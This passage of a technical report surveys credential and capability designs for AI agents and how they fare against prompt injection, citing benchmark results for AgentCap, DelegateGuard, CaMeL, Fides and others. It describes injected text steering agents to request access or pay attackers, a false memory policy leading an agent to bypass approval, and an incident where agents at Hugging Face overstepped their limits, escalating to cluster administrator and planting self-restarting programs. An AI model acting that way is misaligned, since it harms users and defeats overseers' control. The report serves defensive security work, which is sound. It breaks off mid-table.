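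*Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 64% of the valid leaked secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but the figure fits the title's explanation that companies hesitate to replace a credential when they don't know which programs depend on it. A credential that expires every hour removes this problem because every program that uses it already has a way to get a new one.

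Secrets stored on developers' machines are at risk too. Microsoft describes malware called "s1ngularity" that took over AI command-line tools already installed on victims' computers and used them to look for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

A short-lived token offers little protection if an attacker can use a permanent secret to get new ones. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* that GitGuardian also found 474 leaked GitHub application keys that still worked, some with administrator access. An application uses its key to request tokens that last an hour, so anyone with the key can keep requesting new ones. The OAuth secrets in Microsoft's report are similar. A company therefore gets the full benefit of just-in-time access only if it doesn't store a permanent secret with the agent. Trusted publishing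 avoids the need for one by having the platform confirm the job's identity.

### How much a short lifetime helps

Suppose an attacker steals a credential at a random moment in its life and has no way to renew it. If the credential lasts for a time T and the attacker first uses it after a delay d, the chance that it still works is

1 − d/T

when d is less than T, and zero otherwise. The table applies this to four delays.

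| Delay before use | 15-minute credential | 1-hour credential | 24-hour credential | 90-day credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 minutes | 60% | 90% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 14 days | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84% |

Short lifetimes work well against people who collect credentials and use or sell them later. For example, they help against the search of public repositories that Microsoft described, because a one-hour token has usually expired by the time anyone finds it.

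Short-lived credentials work badly against an attacker who acts at once. The agents at Hugging Face logged in to a database six minutes after taking over a server, and later became administrators of two clusters within one second. No practical lifetime is short enough to prevent that. An attacker who controls an agent also has more time than the table suggests, because the agent can request a new credential and start with its full lifetime.

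A credential's expiry doesn't undo what someone did with it while it worked. Any account, key or program they created remains until someone finds it. For example, the agents' self-restarting programs at Hugging Face did not depend on the original token.

A short lifetime still limits how long an attacker can use the stolen credential itself, and each renewal is another chance to deny access under a policy or to notice the misuse. But the main protection against fast misuse has to come from restricting what the credential permits.

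### Why an agent needs its own identity

Many agents log in as their users. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that don't show its limits. The portal treats the agent as if it had a doctor's abilities and gives it every patient record, including a video that it can't process. The agent then suggests a diagnosis without having seen the video. If the login had identified the agent as text-only, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

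Giving the agent its own identity also has security benefits. An administrator can block the agent without locking out the user, and investigators can tell whether the agent or the user took an action. The agent can also have fewer permissions than its user.

South and colleagues propose recording the relationship in three tokens, building on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets services confirm who a user is:

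- The user's identity token says who the person is. Existing log-in systems already issue these.
- The agent's identity token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token says that this user has authorised this agent to act for them, and for what.

The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens. It should include an expiry time or a way for services to check whether the user has revoked it. It can also include an address where services send records of what the agent did. A service that receives the tokens can check who authorised the agent and what the authorisation covers.

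This would help with one kind of confused deputy, because the service can require both the user and the agent to have permission to access the target. The employee who asked an agent for everyone's salaries would then not receive them.

Indirect injection gets past this check because the delegation token names the user who set the task, and that user usually has permission. The token contains no information about the third party who wrote the text the agent has just read. South and colleagues acknowledge that agents may be vulnerable to injection, but they propose a design and do not test how much harm it prevents.

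### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard behind GitHub's MCP server, now includes some of these ideas. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (July 2026 revision) requires an agent's software to name the server it wants a token for. The server must reject any token issued for a different server. If it calls another service, it must use a separate token and must not pass on the one it received.

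These rules limit lateral movement, because a token stolen from one tool doesn't work on the others. WorkOS (2026), which sells log-in software, says many implementations still omit them, even though the requirement to name the server dates from June 2025.

The specification recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them. Many OAuth systems also issue a refresh token, which a program uses to get a new access token without asking the user again. A stolen refresh token could cancel the benefit of a short lifetime. For software that can't store a secret securely, such as an application on a user's computer, the specification requires the issuer to replace the refresh token each time it is used. If a thief and the real program both try to use the same one, the issuer can detect the theft.

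All of this applies only to systems that adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorization optional, and its rules cover connections over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Tools that run on the same machine as the agent commonly read their credentials, which may be permanent, from that machine's settings.

### Requests that look reasonable

An agent compromised by prompt injection may be able to request a credential instead of stealing one. Suppose the agent investigating the website's failure reads an error log that includes text from an outsider, and the text leads it to request access to the customer database. Investigations of this kind often require the database, so a policy based on the agent's role, the system and the time of day will probably allow the request. Reviewing the reason given in the request doesn't help much, because the compromised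 agent wrote it.

Hugging Face's cluster had a version of this weakness, since it issued the storage software's tokens to the agents on request. trackr.live suggests checking whether the account in such a request belongs to a program running on the server that sent it. This is a better test than the requester's explanation because it relies on a fact the requester can't supply. A company could apply the same idea to its agents by approving access to a server only while a staff member has an incident open for that server.

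The user can also set limits before the agent reads anything from outsiders. South and colleagues suggest letting the user describe the limits in ordinary language and having a model translate them into formal rules, which the user reviews and conventional software enforces. They consider ordinary language too imprecise to enforce directly, since people and models may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data". They also prefer rules about resources, such as files and databases, to rules about tasks, because resources are easier to list. An agent fooled by an injection still can't reach a resource that the rules don't allow.

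Just-in-time access has the same weakness as least privilege. If the website agent sometimes needs the database, the user's rules will have to allow it.

### Do people read what they approve?

A company can send doubtful requests to a person, but the person may approve them out of habit. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant frequent requests without proper review, but don't measure it. Microsoft reports that its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, saw people ignore approval prompts. In other tests, a false policy stored in an agent's memory led the agent to bypass approval.

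In a 2012 study of Android users by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when they installed an application. Administrators deciding whether to give an agent access to a production server could pay attention much more often, because they have more training and more at stake than someone installing a game. But they may also see dozens of requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate, and have little reason to suspect the next one.

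Even a careful reviewer may not have enough information to judge a request. In the website agent example, an honest investigation would produce the same request for database access. The reviewer would have to check the log that the agent read, and someone dealing with an outage doesn't have time to do that.

A company that finds the requests tiresome can approve whole categories in advance. The agent then receives a credential whenever it requests one, which is close to standing access for anyone who controls the agent. The credential's short lifetime still protects against someone who steals it and tries to use it later. Human approval is probably most useful when a company reserves it for rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or publishing a release. South and colleagues similarly recommend fixed rules for common cases and a person for rare or sensitive ones.

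### The system that issues credentials

Just-in-time access makes the broker an attractive target, since whoever controls it can issue credentials to themselves. The Hugging Face agents came close to this when they read the private key that signed the company's identity tokens. According to trackr.live, a stolen signing key doesn't expire the way stolen tokens do, and the issuer has no record of the tokens a thief makes with it.

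Rules that tie a token to one service, like those in MCP, stop someone from reusing an existing token at another service. They don't help when someone has the signing key, because that person can make a new token for any service that trusts the key.

Replacing the key may not end the problem immediately, because many services save a copy of the list of trusted keys and check for changes only occasionally, in some cases every few hours. Until a service updates its copy, it still accepts tokens signed with the old key. trackr.live advises companies to find out how long each of their services takes to update, which few have done.

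A company can keep the signing key in hardware or a cloud service that signs tokens without revealing the key. This prevents theft of the key, but an intruder who controls the broker could still request signatures. trackr.live therefore recommends a separate program that checks the account, service and lifetime in each request before the token is signed. The extra step adds some delay, and the company can't issue new credentials if the signing service fails. Agents that repair outages would need an emergency route that doesn't depend on the broker, and that route is a form of standing access.

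### What governments recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is non-binding guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies. CyberScoop reports that the agencies recommend giving each agent a verified identity secured by cryptography and using short-lived credentials.

The United States has finished its general guidance on tokens but not its guidance on agents' identities. In September 2026, NIST (2026) published its final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which it worked on with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

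The main document on agents, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), is still a draft. This NIST concept paper from February proposes a project to show how existing standards could apply to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user who delegated authority to it, and log its actions under its own identity. They also plan to draw on the token guidelines and to track where an agent's instructions and data came from.

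Booth and colleagues leave several of the hardest questions open: how to revoke an agent's keys, whether its identity should last for one task or permanently, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. According to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST followed it on 27 October with a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which is not a standard.

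Two other recent documents deal with agents' behaviour more broadly. Version 1.0 of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), released in October, sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for agents that they define much as NIST earlier defined AI agents. The practices address incidents like the one at Hugging Face, in which agents exceed their limits without instructions from their operator or an attacker. They include preparing technical controls, shutting down unwanted activity, and verifying containment before letting the agents resume. The other document is a draft list of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, on which NIST (2026) is accepting comments until 18 December 2026.

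The identity project would at first cover only agents that a company runs itself. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so a company that lets customers' or suppliers' agents connect to its systems will have to decide on its own how much to trust the identities they present.

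## What changes when permission is carried by a capability?

A short-lived credential doesn't stop an agent from acting as a confused deputy. Until the credential expires, the agent can use it on any target it covers, including one named in a stranger's text. Capabilities address this by combining a resource's name and the permission to use it in a single token. A program can't refer to the resource without presenting that token, which also determines what the program may do with the resource.

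### How a capability would have protected the billing file

A Tymshare user overwrote the billing file by passing the file's name to the compiler. Hardy explains that, with capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler one for writing to the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler would write each kind of output with the capability meant for it and would never need to look up a file by name.

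A user without permission to write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass to the compiler, even if they know the file's name. The compiler writes the user's output using the capability the user passes to it rather than its own authority, so it doesn't need a list of sensitive files.

Hardy and his colleagues built the KeyKOS operating system on this principle. They had feared that capabilities would fill most of its storage, but their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms. Hardy also warned that adding capabilities to a conventional permission system could combine the disadvantages of both. Designers of agent systems mostly have to take that risk, since the services their agents use still rely on passwords and ordinary tokens.

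An agent built this way would start with no standing permissions and receive capabilities for the resources its task involves. If a user asked it to look through the issues in a public repository, and one issue mentioned a private repository, the agent would learn the private repository's name but have no token to access it. The agent in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, which copied private data into a public code change, could not have read that data under this design.

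Unlike Hardy's compiler, whose code always used the right capability for each output, an agent that holds several capabilities chooses among them with a language model, and injected text can influence the choice. The protection therefore comes mainly from limiting which capabilities the agent holds.

Some designs keep capabilities away from the model. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the software around a coding agent stores them. Each one pairs an effect, such as writing a file, with a condition, such as staying inside one directory. The model proposes a call, and the software allows it if any stored capability covers it. This prevents the model from leaking a token, but it gives up part of Hardy's idea because the model again names a target, and the store works much like a list of permissions that lasts for the session.

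### Macaroons

KeyKOS could stop programs from forging capabilities because it controlled the whole machine. Tokens that travel between different companies' servers need cryptography to prevent forgery. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it.

A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The service computes the signature with HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can work out the key from the code. In one example, a storage service with secret key K issues a token for all its data, and two holders in turn narrow it:

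s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only blocks 100 to 500")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only reading")

Each holder uses the signature they received as the key for the next step, then passes on only the new signature. Someone who receives s₂ can add another caveat but can't remove one, because that would require s₁ or s₀. When the token comes back with a request, the service recomputes the chain from K and checks that the request meets every caveat.

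This suits agents that divide a task among themselves. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that receives a user's question about a project. It narrows the token to the company's project system and passes it to a second agent, which narrows it to read-only access and passes it to a third. If the third agent then tries to delete the project, the service refuses the request.

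*AIP* (2026) notes that only the server that issues an OAuth token can narrow it, so an agent has to contact that server before each handover or pass on the token with all its permissions. Veski and colleagues found that narrowing a macaroon was about 30 times faster than an OAuth exchange. The time saved is small compared with the time a model takes to respond, but developers have less reason to skip the narrowing when it doesn't require contacting a central server at each handover.

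*AIP* also criticises caveats as too simple to express time limits or conditions on a tool's parameters. That seems mistaken, since Birgisson and colleagues give examples of both. A limit on the number of calls is harder, because some service has to keep count.

Macaroons have other weaknesses. Only the service that holds the root key can verify a macaroon. Anyone who steals one can use it, unless a caveat ties it to something the thief lacks, such as a network address. Birgisson and colleagues suggest lifetimes as short as a few seconds, or a caveat that requires fresh proof from another service that, for example, the user is still logged in.

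Attenuation also can't determine how much authority a task needs. Veski and colleagues use a small text-matching model to choose the initial permissions from the user's question, before any agent starts work. About 90% of the time, the chosen permissions included everything the question needed. In the remaining cases, the agents lack at least one permission they need. Even a sufficient set can include extra permissions that an injection could use.

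### How much narrowing reduces an agent's reach

*Delegation Without Trust* simulated 2,000 random scenarios in which one agent gave another a task and an attacker then took over the second agent. The attacker could perform all 8,100 possible actions when the first agent had passed on its full credential, and an average of 1.5 when it had passed on a narrowed capability.

The average is low because the simulated tasks needed only one or two actions and the narrowed token allowed exactly those. The more useful result is that, with such a token, an attacker's reach depends on the size of the task and no longer grows with the company. But the simulation counted only the actions a token permits, not the other systems an attacker could reach through those actions.

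The paper comes from VotalAI, which sells an access-control product based on the same principles. The paper's test system also tied each token to the program that received it, so a stolen token didn't work elsewhere. That protection failed, as the researchers expected, when the attacker could also present the victim program's identity.

### Offering a tool and authorising a call

In agent software, "capability" often has a looser meaning. "Capability gating" usually means choosing which tools the model can see, without issuing a token for a particular resource. The three agent frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited check that the tool the model picked exists, and they may check that its arguments have the right format. None checks by default whether the agent is allowed to perform the requested action on the given target.

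To demonstrate the gap, he used LangChain to connect a payment tool to a simulated merchant. Instead of using a live model, he supplied a fixed request to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out. He then sent the same request through ScopeGate, his own authorization gateway, which rejected it because the attacker's account was not on the merchant's list of verified accounts.

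Because the request was fixed, this test doesn't measure how often a real model would make it. For that, Mellafe Zuvic cites his separate sandboxed tests of 27 models, in which injections made the harmful action look like part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time and the 15 flagship models 19%. A company that uses a cheaper model may therefore depend more on the gateway.

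ScopeGate checks in turn that its policy covers the tool, that restricted details are on an approved list, that any payment is below a ceiling, and that the request has a trusted identifier to prevent accidental repeats, and it refuses any request that fails a check. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised requests from a model that received its refusals and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate requests, though ten is too few to show how it would affect everyday work. The prepared attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a number, so bugs in the gateway itself can let an attacker through.

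Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model, even indirectly. This is stricter than Progent, in which a language model drafts the rules. The requirement removes one way to corrupt the policy, but someone must then approve every account before the agent can pay it.

*Delegation Without Trust* found the same gap in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen by testing LangGraph and inspecting the code of the other two. None of the three is advertised as an authorization system, so the gap is better described as work left to the developer than as a flaw in the code.

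### AgentCap: a token for each request

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a system that issues a capability for each action an agent proposes. The agent names the tool, fills in the details and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine then issues a signed token only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system has not isolated the agent for suspicious behaviour.
- The policy lists the tool.
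- The policy permits that tool for the declared intent.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds any capabilities that must come first.
- The new capability would not complete a forbidden combination.
- Sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source.

The agent sends the token with its call to a separate authorization gateway. The gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token belongs to this agent, matches the action and resource, and is still valid, then forwards the call.

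| Token field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Agent and session | Prevents another agent or session from using the token |
| Action and resource | Limits the token to one kind of operation on one resource |
| Intent | Records the purpose the agent declared |
| Issue time and expiry | Limit how long the token works |
| Call budget | Limits the number of calls |
| Prerequisites | List the capabilities the agent had to hold first |
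| Forbidden combinations | List the groups of capabilities the agent can't hold together |
| Trust score, identifier and audit record | Link the token to the decision that produced it |

In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call, and the agent must first hold a token for reading the balance. The declared intent adds little security by itself, because the model supplies it and a manipulated agent can declare any purpose on the permitted list.

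An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session. If a, r, b, e and d are the parent token's action, resource, budget, expiry time and remaining delegation depth, the child token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

When an agent passes on an AgentCap token, the child token allows the same action on the same resource, with no more calls and no more time than its parent. The allowed depth falls at every handover, so the chain has to end. Unlike a macaroon, the token can't be narrowed to part of its resource at handover. The rule compares each child only with its parent, so by itself it would let an agent with a limit of five calls give five to each of three helpers. The gateway would need to count the helpers' calls together.

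The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal or other suspicious event multiplies it by 0.7, while each normal action closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three suspicious events in a row lead the system to isolate the agent. This limits how long an attacker can probe for weaknesses, but it could disrupt legitimate work. Sending money in the banking example requires a score of at least 0.8. With the default settings, a single refusal would reduce the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could make a payment. An outsider who can provoke one bad request could therefore stop an agent from paying bills.

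### AgentCap's results on two benchmarks

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent one of 97 legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill, and places an injection in the data it reads, for example an instruction to send money to the attacker. Conventional code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the task and whether the attack succeeded.

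*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is simpler. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases, each starting just after the agent has read the injected text. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool next or, in data theft cases, retrieves the data and then sends it to the attacker.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success rate, without → with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without → with AgentCap | Loss of utility with no attack |
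|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

AgentCap greatly reduced successful attacks, with moderate drawbacks. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only required the agent to write something in its answer, which a gateway on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a detail the policy didn't protect, or text from a field it didn't mark as untrusted.

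It's unclear how much of the improvement came from capabilities. An injected payment to an attacker can have the same action, resource and intent as a legitimate one, and a token without a condition on the recipient would allow both. AgentCap blocks the injected payment because the recipient's account number came only from untrusted text. Suresh and Gao did not run the benchmarks without this check, so their results measure the combined effect of the tokens and the check.

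A smaller test included time and call limits on their own. In a scenario with three malicious calls, an agent with ambient authority carried out all three, while AgentCap blocked them all. A version with only a lifetime and a call budget let eight calls through before the budget ran out. Such limits can eventually end an attack, but they don't distinguish the calls the user wanted from the rest.

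Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on AgentDojo and report that AgentCap had a lower attack success rate and higher utility. With GPT-4o, the agent under attack completed 59.64% of its legitimate tasks with Progent and 74.88% with AgentCap. Progent often blocked legitimate calls because its rules allowed only the details that the model predicted from the user's request.

This comparison favours AgentCap, because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies themselves for each part of the benchmark, while a model wrote Progent's. Progent's attack success rate with GPT-4o must have been above AgentCap's 5.09%, yet Progent's developers had reported 1.0% on the same benchmark with a different set-up. Progent's results differed this much between two tests, which is a reason not to rank designs on small differences.

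Suresh and Gao froze their policies before the tests and included no rules aimed at particular injections, which makes the results more credible. But they wrote the policies knowing the benchmark's legitimate tasks, and a company can't list every request its staff will make. They also ran each test only once, on models that OpenAI has since replaced, and reported no benchmark tests of attacks designed to get around AgentCap. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops a known attack but fails against one adapted to the defence.

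### DelegateGuard: permission that ends with the task

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that hand work to other agents. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent has a helper agent format the result. A clause in the contract tells the helper to send the contract's restrictions to an outside address.

Software outside the model gives the first agent a capability based on the user's request. It names the holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times agents may pass the authority on. DelegateGuard allows an action only if

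- the agent holds the capability;
- the purpose, operation and destination are within its limits;
- it covers every kind of data in the action; and
- neither it nor any capability above it in the chain has been revoked.

An agent can give a helper no more authority than it has itself in any respect, and the helper's delegation depth must be smaller. In the example, the helper may transform the text and send it to the user. The outside address is not among the helper's permitted destinations, so DelegateGuard blocks anything the helper tries to send there.

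Revoking a capability also revokes every capability derived from it. This matters when helpers take jobs from a queue, because a helper may start work after the user has cancelled the task, and a token it received earlier would otherwise still be valid.

Two small open models followed the injected instructions in 42 and 44 of 45 tests, and DelegateGuard blocked every resulting action. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that any correct implementation would do this, because each attack asked for something outside the agent's permissions. They therefore designed 26 more attacks, most of them within those permissions, and compared several defences.

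| Defence | Attacks that leaked data, out of 26 | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Rules on where labelled data may go | 3 | 0 |
| Scan of outgoing messages for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

By this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list of destinations. It did better in ten other tests, where it allowed none of the helper's actions and the list allowed all of them. In five, the helper tried to act after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, it tried to send a listed destination a kind of data it had no permission to move. A company whose agents rarely delegate work may therefore gain little from using DelegateGuard instead of a simple list.

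The results also depend on the initial permissions. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the policy "for convenience", 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeeded. Most other policy mistakes either made no difference or blocked legitimate work, which someone would notice. A reviewer with little time should therefore check the outside destinations first.

### Destinations that outsiders can see

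All three leaks with DelegateGuard occurred in code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. In a run of complete tasks with a live model, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked tasks to nine, again all in code review.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can close the gap. Let x stand for everything the monitor considers: the holder, purpose, operation, data labels, destination and chain of delegation. Let m be the content of the message. If the decision D ignores the content, then for any two messages

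D(x, m₁) = D(x, m₂)

Suppose m₁ is a harmless review comment and m₂ contains a secret. The monitor has to allow m₁ for the agent to do its job, so it also allows m₂. Anyone who can see the destination can then read the secret. This is Proposition 1 of the paper, and it applies equally to AgentCap or a macaroon if its rules don't restrict message content.

The proposition assumes that both messages have the same labels. If a reliable system marks data as private and the rules forbid sending private data to a public page, the monitor can block the message. The monitor lacked this protection in the code-review tests because the task involved posting about the confidential material and the agent could declare its own labels.

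An alternative, scanning the content, caught every leak in the comparison but also blocked four of five legitimate actions. The leaks were easy to detect because the researchers had planted a known marker in the secret. Real secrets have no such marker, and an agent can reword them.

An agent can only leak what it can read, so a designer can also limit leaks by restricting what it can read. GitHub's agents in the GitLost test needed to post public comments, and by Proposition 1, a content-blind monitor could not have separated the good comments from the bad. But an agent with no capability to read the private repository would have had nothing from it to post.

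### Repositories and servers

AgentDojo and InjecAgent consist mostly of office and consumer tasks. Neither has a build server to take over or a cloud role that leads to other accounts, so neither measures lateral movement. Two other studies come closer to infrastructure.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that gives a coding agent temporary capabilities for files in a repository. In one task, the agent starts with access to one source file and its tests, then asks for a second file that the change also affects. PORTICO grants access to the second file and withdraws it once the tests pass. The agent's own claim that it has finished neither ends nor extends that access.

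In ten tests, the agent tried to use withdrawn access, and PORTICO refused every time. A version that made the same grants but never withdrew them allowed all ten attempts. This confirms that revocation works, but the tests don't measure how often an attacker would benefit from leftover access. Ending a permission when the work ends fits the task more closely than a timer, which may run out too early or leave access open for an hour after the agent has finished. This requires someone to specify in advance which files a task may need and which event closes the access.

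*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) keeps a server's SSH key in a separate broker. The agent receives a capability that fixes the server, account, form of the command and number of arguments. The broker checks the request, confirms that it has reached the right server, and runs the command itself. This added about 0.2 milliseconds to a command that took 7.5.

The security tests provide less support for the SSH part of CapSeal. With web services, both comparison systems revealed their secret key in every trial and CapSeal never did. With SSH, no system leaked a key or ran a forbidden command, not even the unprotected ones, so the tests could not show any benefit. Jin and colleagues used a local SSH server and left tests on remote machines for later. The case for capabilities on servers therefore rests on the design. A permitted command can also do a lot of damage if it restarts or reconfigures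 an important system.

All of these systems depend on every action passing through the gateway. That is easier to arrange for an email assistant with a fixed set of tools than for an agent that runs commands. A gateway on tool calls would not have covered the Cline job's access to the shared build cache, or the tokens that the agents at Hugging Face requested directly from the cluster. A gateway helps there only if the machine has no credentials or connections that bypass it. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend network rules that stop agents from connecting to outside hosts on their own, and an operator would need similar rules for internal services such as the build cache.

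## Can permission depend on where the agent's data came from?

An agent with permission to make payments may still send money to an attacker if it takes the account number from text a stranger wrote. AgentCap guards against this by checking where the number came from.

Several research systems extend this check to everything the agent reads. They attach a label to each piece of data, carry the label along as the agent works, and check it before each tool call. Computer scientists have studied this technique, called information-flow control, since the 1970s.

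### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL comes from the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 design, which divides the agent between two models. A privileged model controls the tools and receives only the user's request. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, which the privileged model refers to only by a placeholder name.

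Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a weakness that CaMeL's developers found in his design. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent then carries out the planned steps and sends the document to the attacker.

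CaMeL deals with this in three stages:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
3. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter sends the document only if the policy trusts that address. Otherwise it can ask the user.

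These labels are called "capabilities" in CaMeL, which is confusing because, unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't grant access. Each label describes a piece of data, and the policy uses that description to allow or refuse a call.

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original result as a near-zero attack success rate with high utility. However, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at up to 30% of task completion for CaMeL and similar systems on AgentDojo.

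Later tests mostly confirm the security but differ on utility. In *AttriGuard* (2026), no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 completed only 38% of tasks when nobody was attacking. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which used newly generated cases, CaMeL lowered the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% and had a utility of 27.5%. In the same test, PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, let 7.5% of attacks through but kept utility at 90%. The percentages in that test are all multiples of 2.5, so the sample may have been as small as 40 cases, and the security difference between the two defences as small as two attacks. A fixed set of attacks also favours a filter like PromptArmor, since a real attacker can keep rewording the text until the filter misses it.

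How much utility an agent loses under CaMeL depends partly on the model. Before seeing any tool's output, the privileged model has to write a program that handles it, which is hard for weaker models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

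### How a label travels from an email to a message

Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted or untrusted. The other lists who may read it. If the agent derives z from x and y, then z is untrusted if either x or y is, and

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

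Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their three newest emails and send the summary to a colleague.

1. The agent fetches the emails. Outsiders can write to the inbox, so Fides labels the text untrusted and stores it in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
2. The planning model has a second model, without tools, summarise the variable's contents. The summary goes into a new variable and inherits the untrusted label.
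3. The planning model calls the messaging tool with two arguments: the colleague's name, which came from the user, and the summary variable. The policy requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted message text, so the call goes ahead.

If the recipient's name had come from one of the emails, Fides would have blocked the call. A stricter policy could also require the colleague to be on the summary's list of permitted readers. Neither policy ensures that the summary is accurate, because an email can still cause the second model to leave something out.

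*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the emails in the agent's conversation, where they could influence everything that follows. If the user next asked the agent to pay the rent, a strict tracker would treat that payment as untrusted too. RTBAS therefore estimates which parts of the conversation the next call depends on, using either a second language model or a small trained network. It blanks out the other parts and labels the call according to what remains. If the call breaks the policy, RTBAS asks the user. A wrong estimate should mainly make the agent less useful, because the model can't follow text that RTBAS has blanked out.

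Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies, with a 2% loss of utility under attack. Fides also let no real attack through. When its policy checks were switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. Hiding the text therefore prevented most of the attacks, but the checks were needed to stop the rest.

Fides's perfect score depends on perfect labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The result therefore supports the claim that Fides's enforcement works, but provides little evidence that a company could label its own data correctly.

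The checks also cost a lot of utility. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
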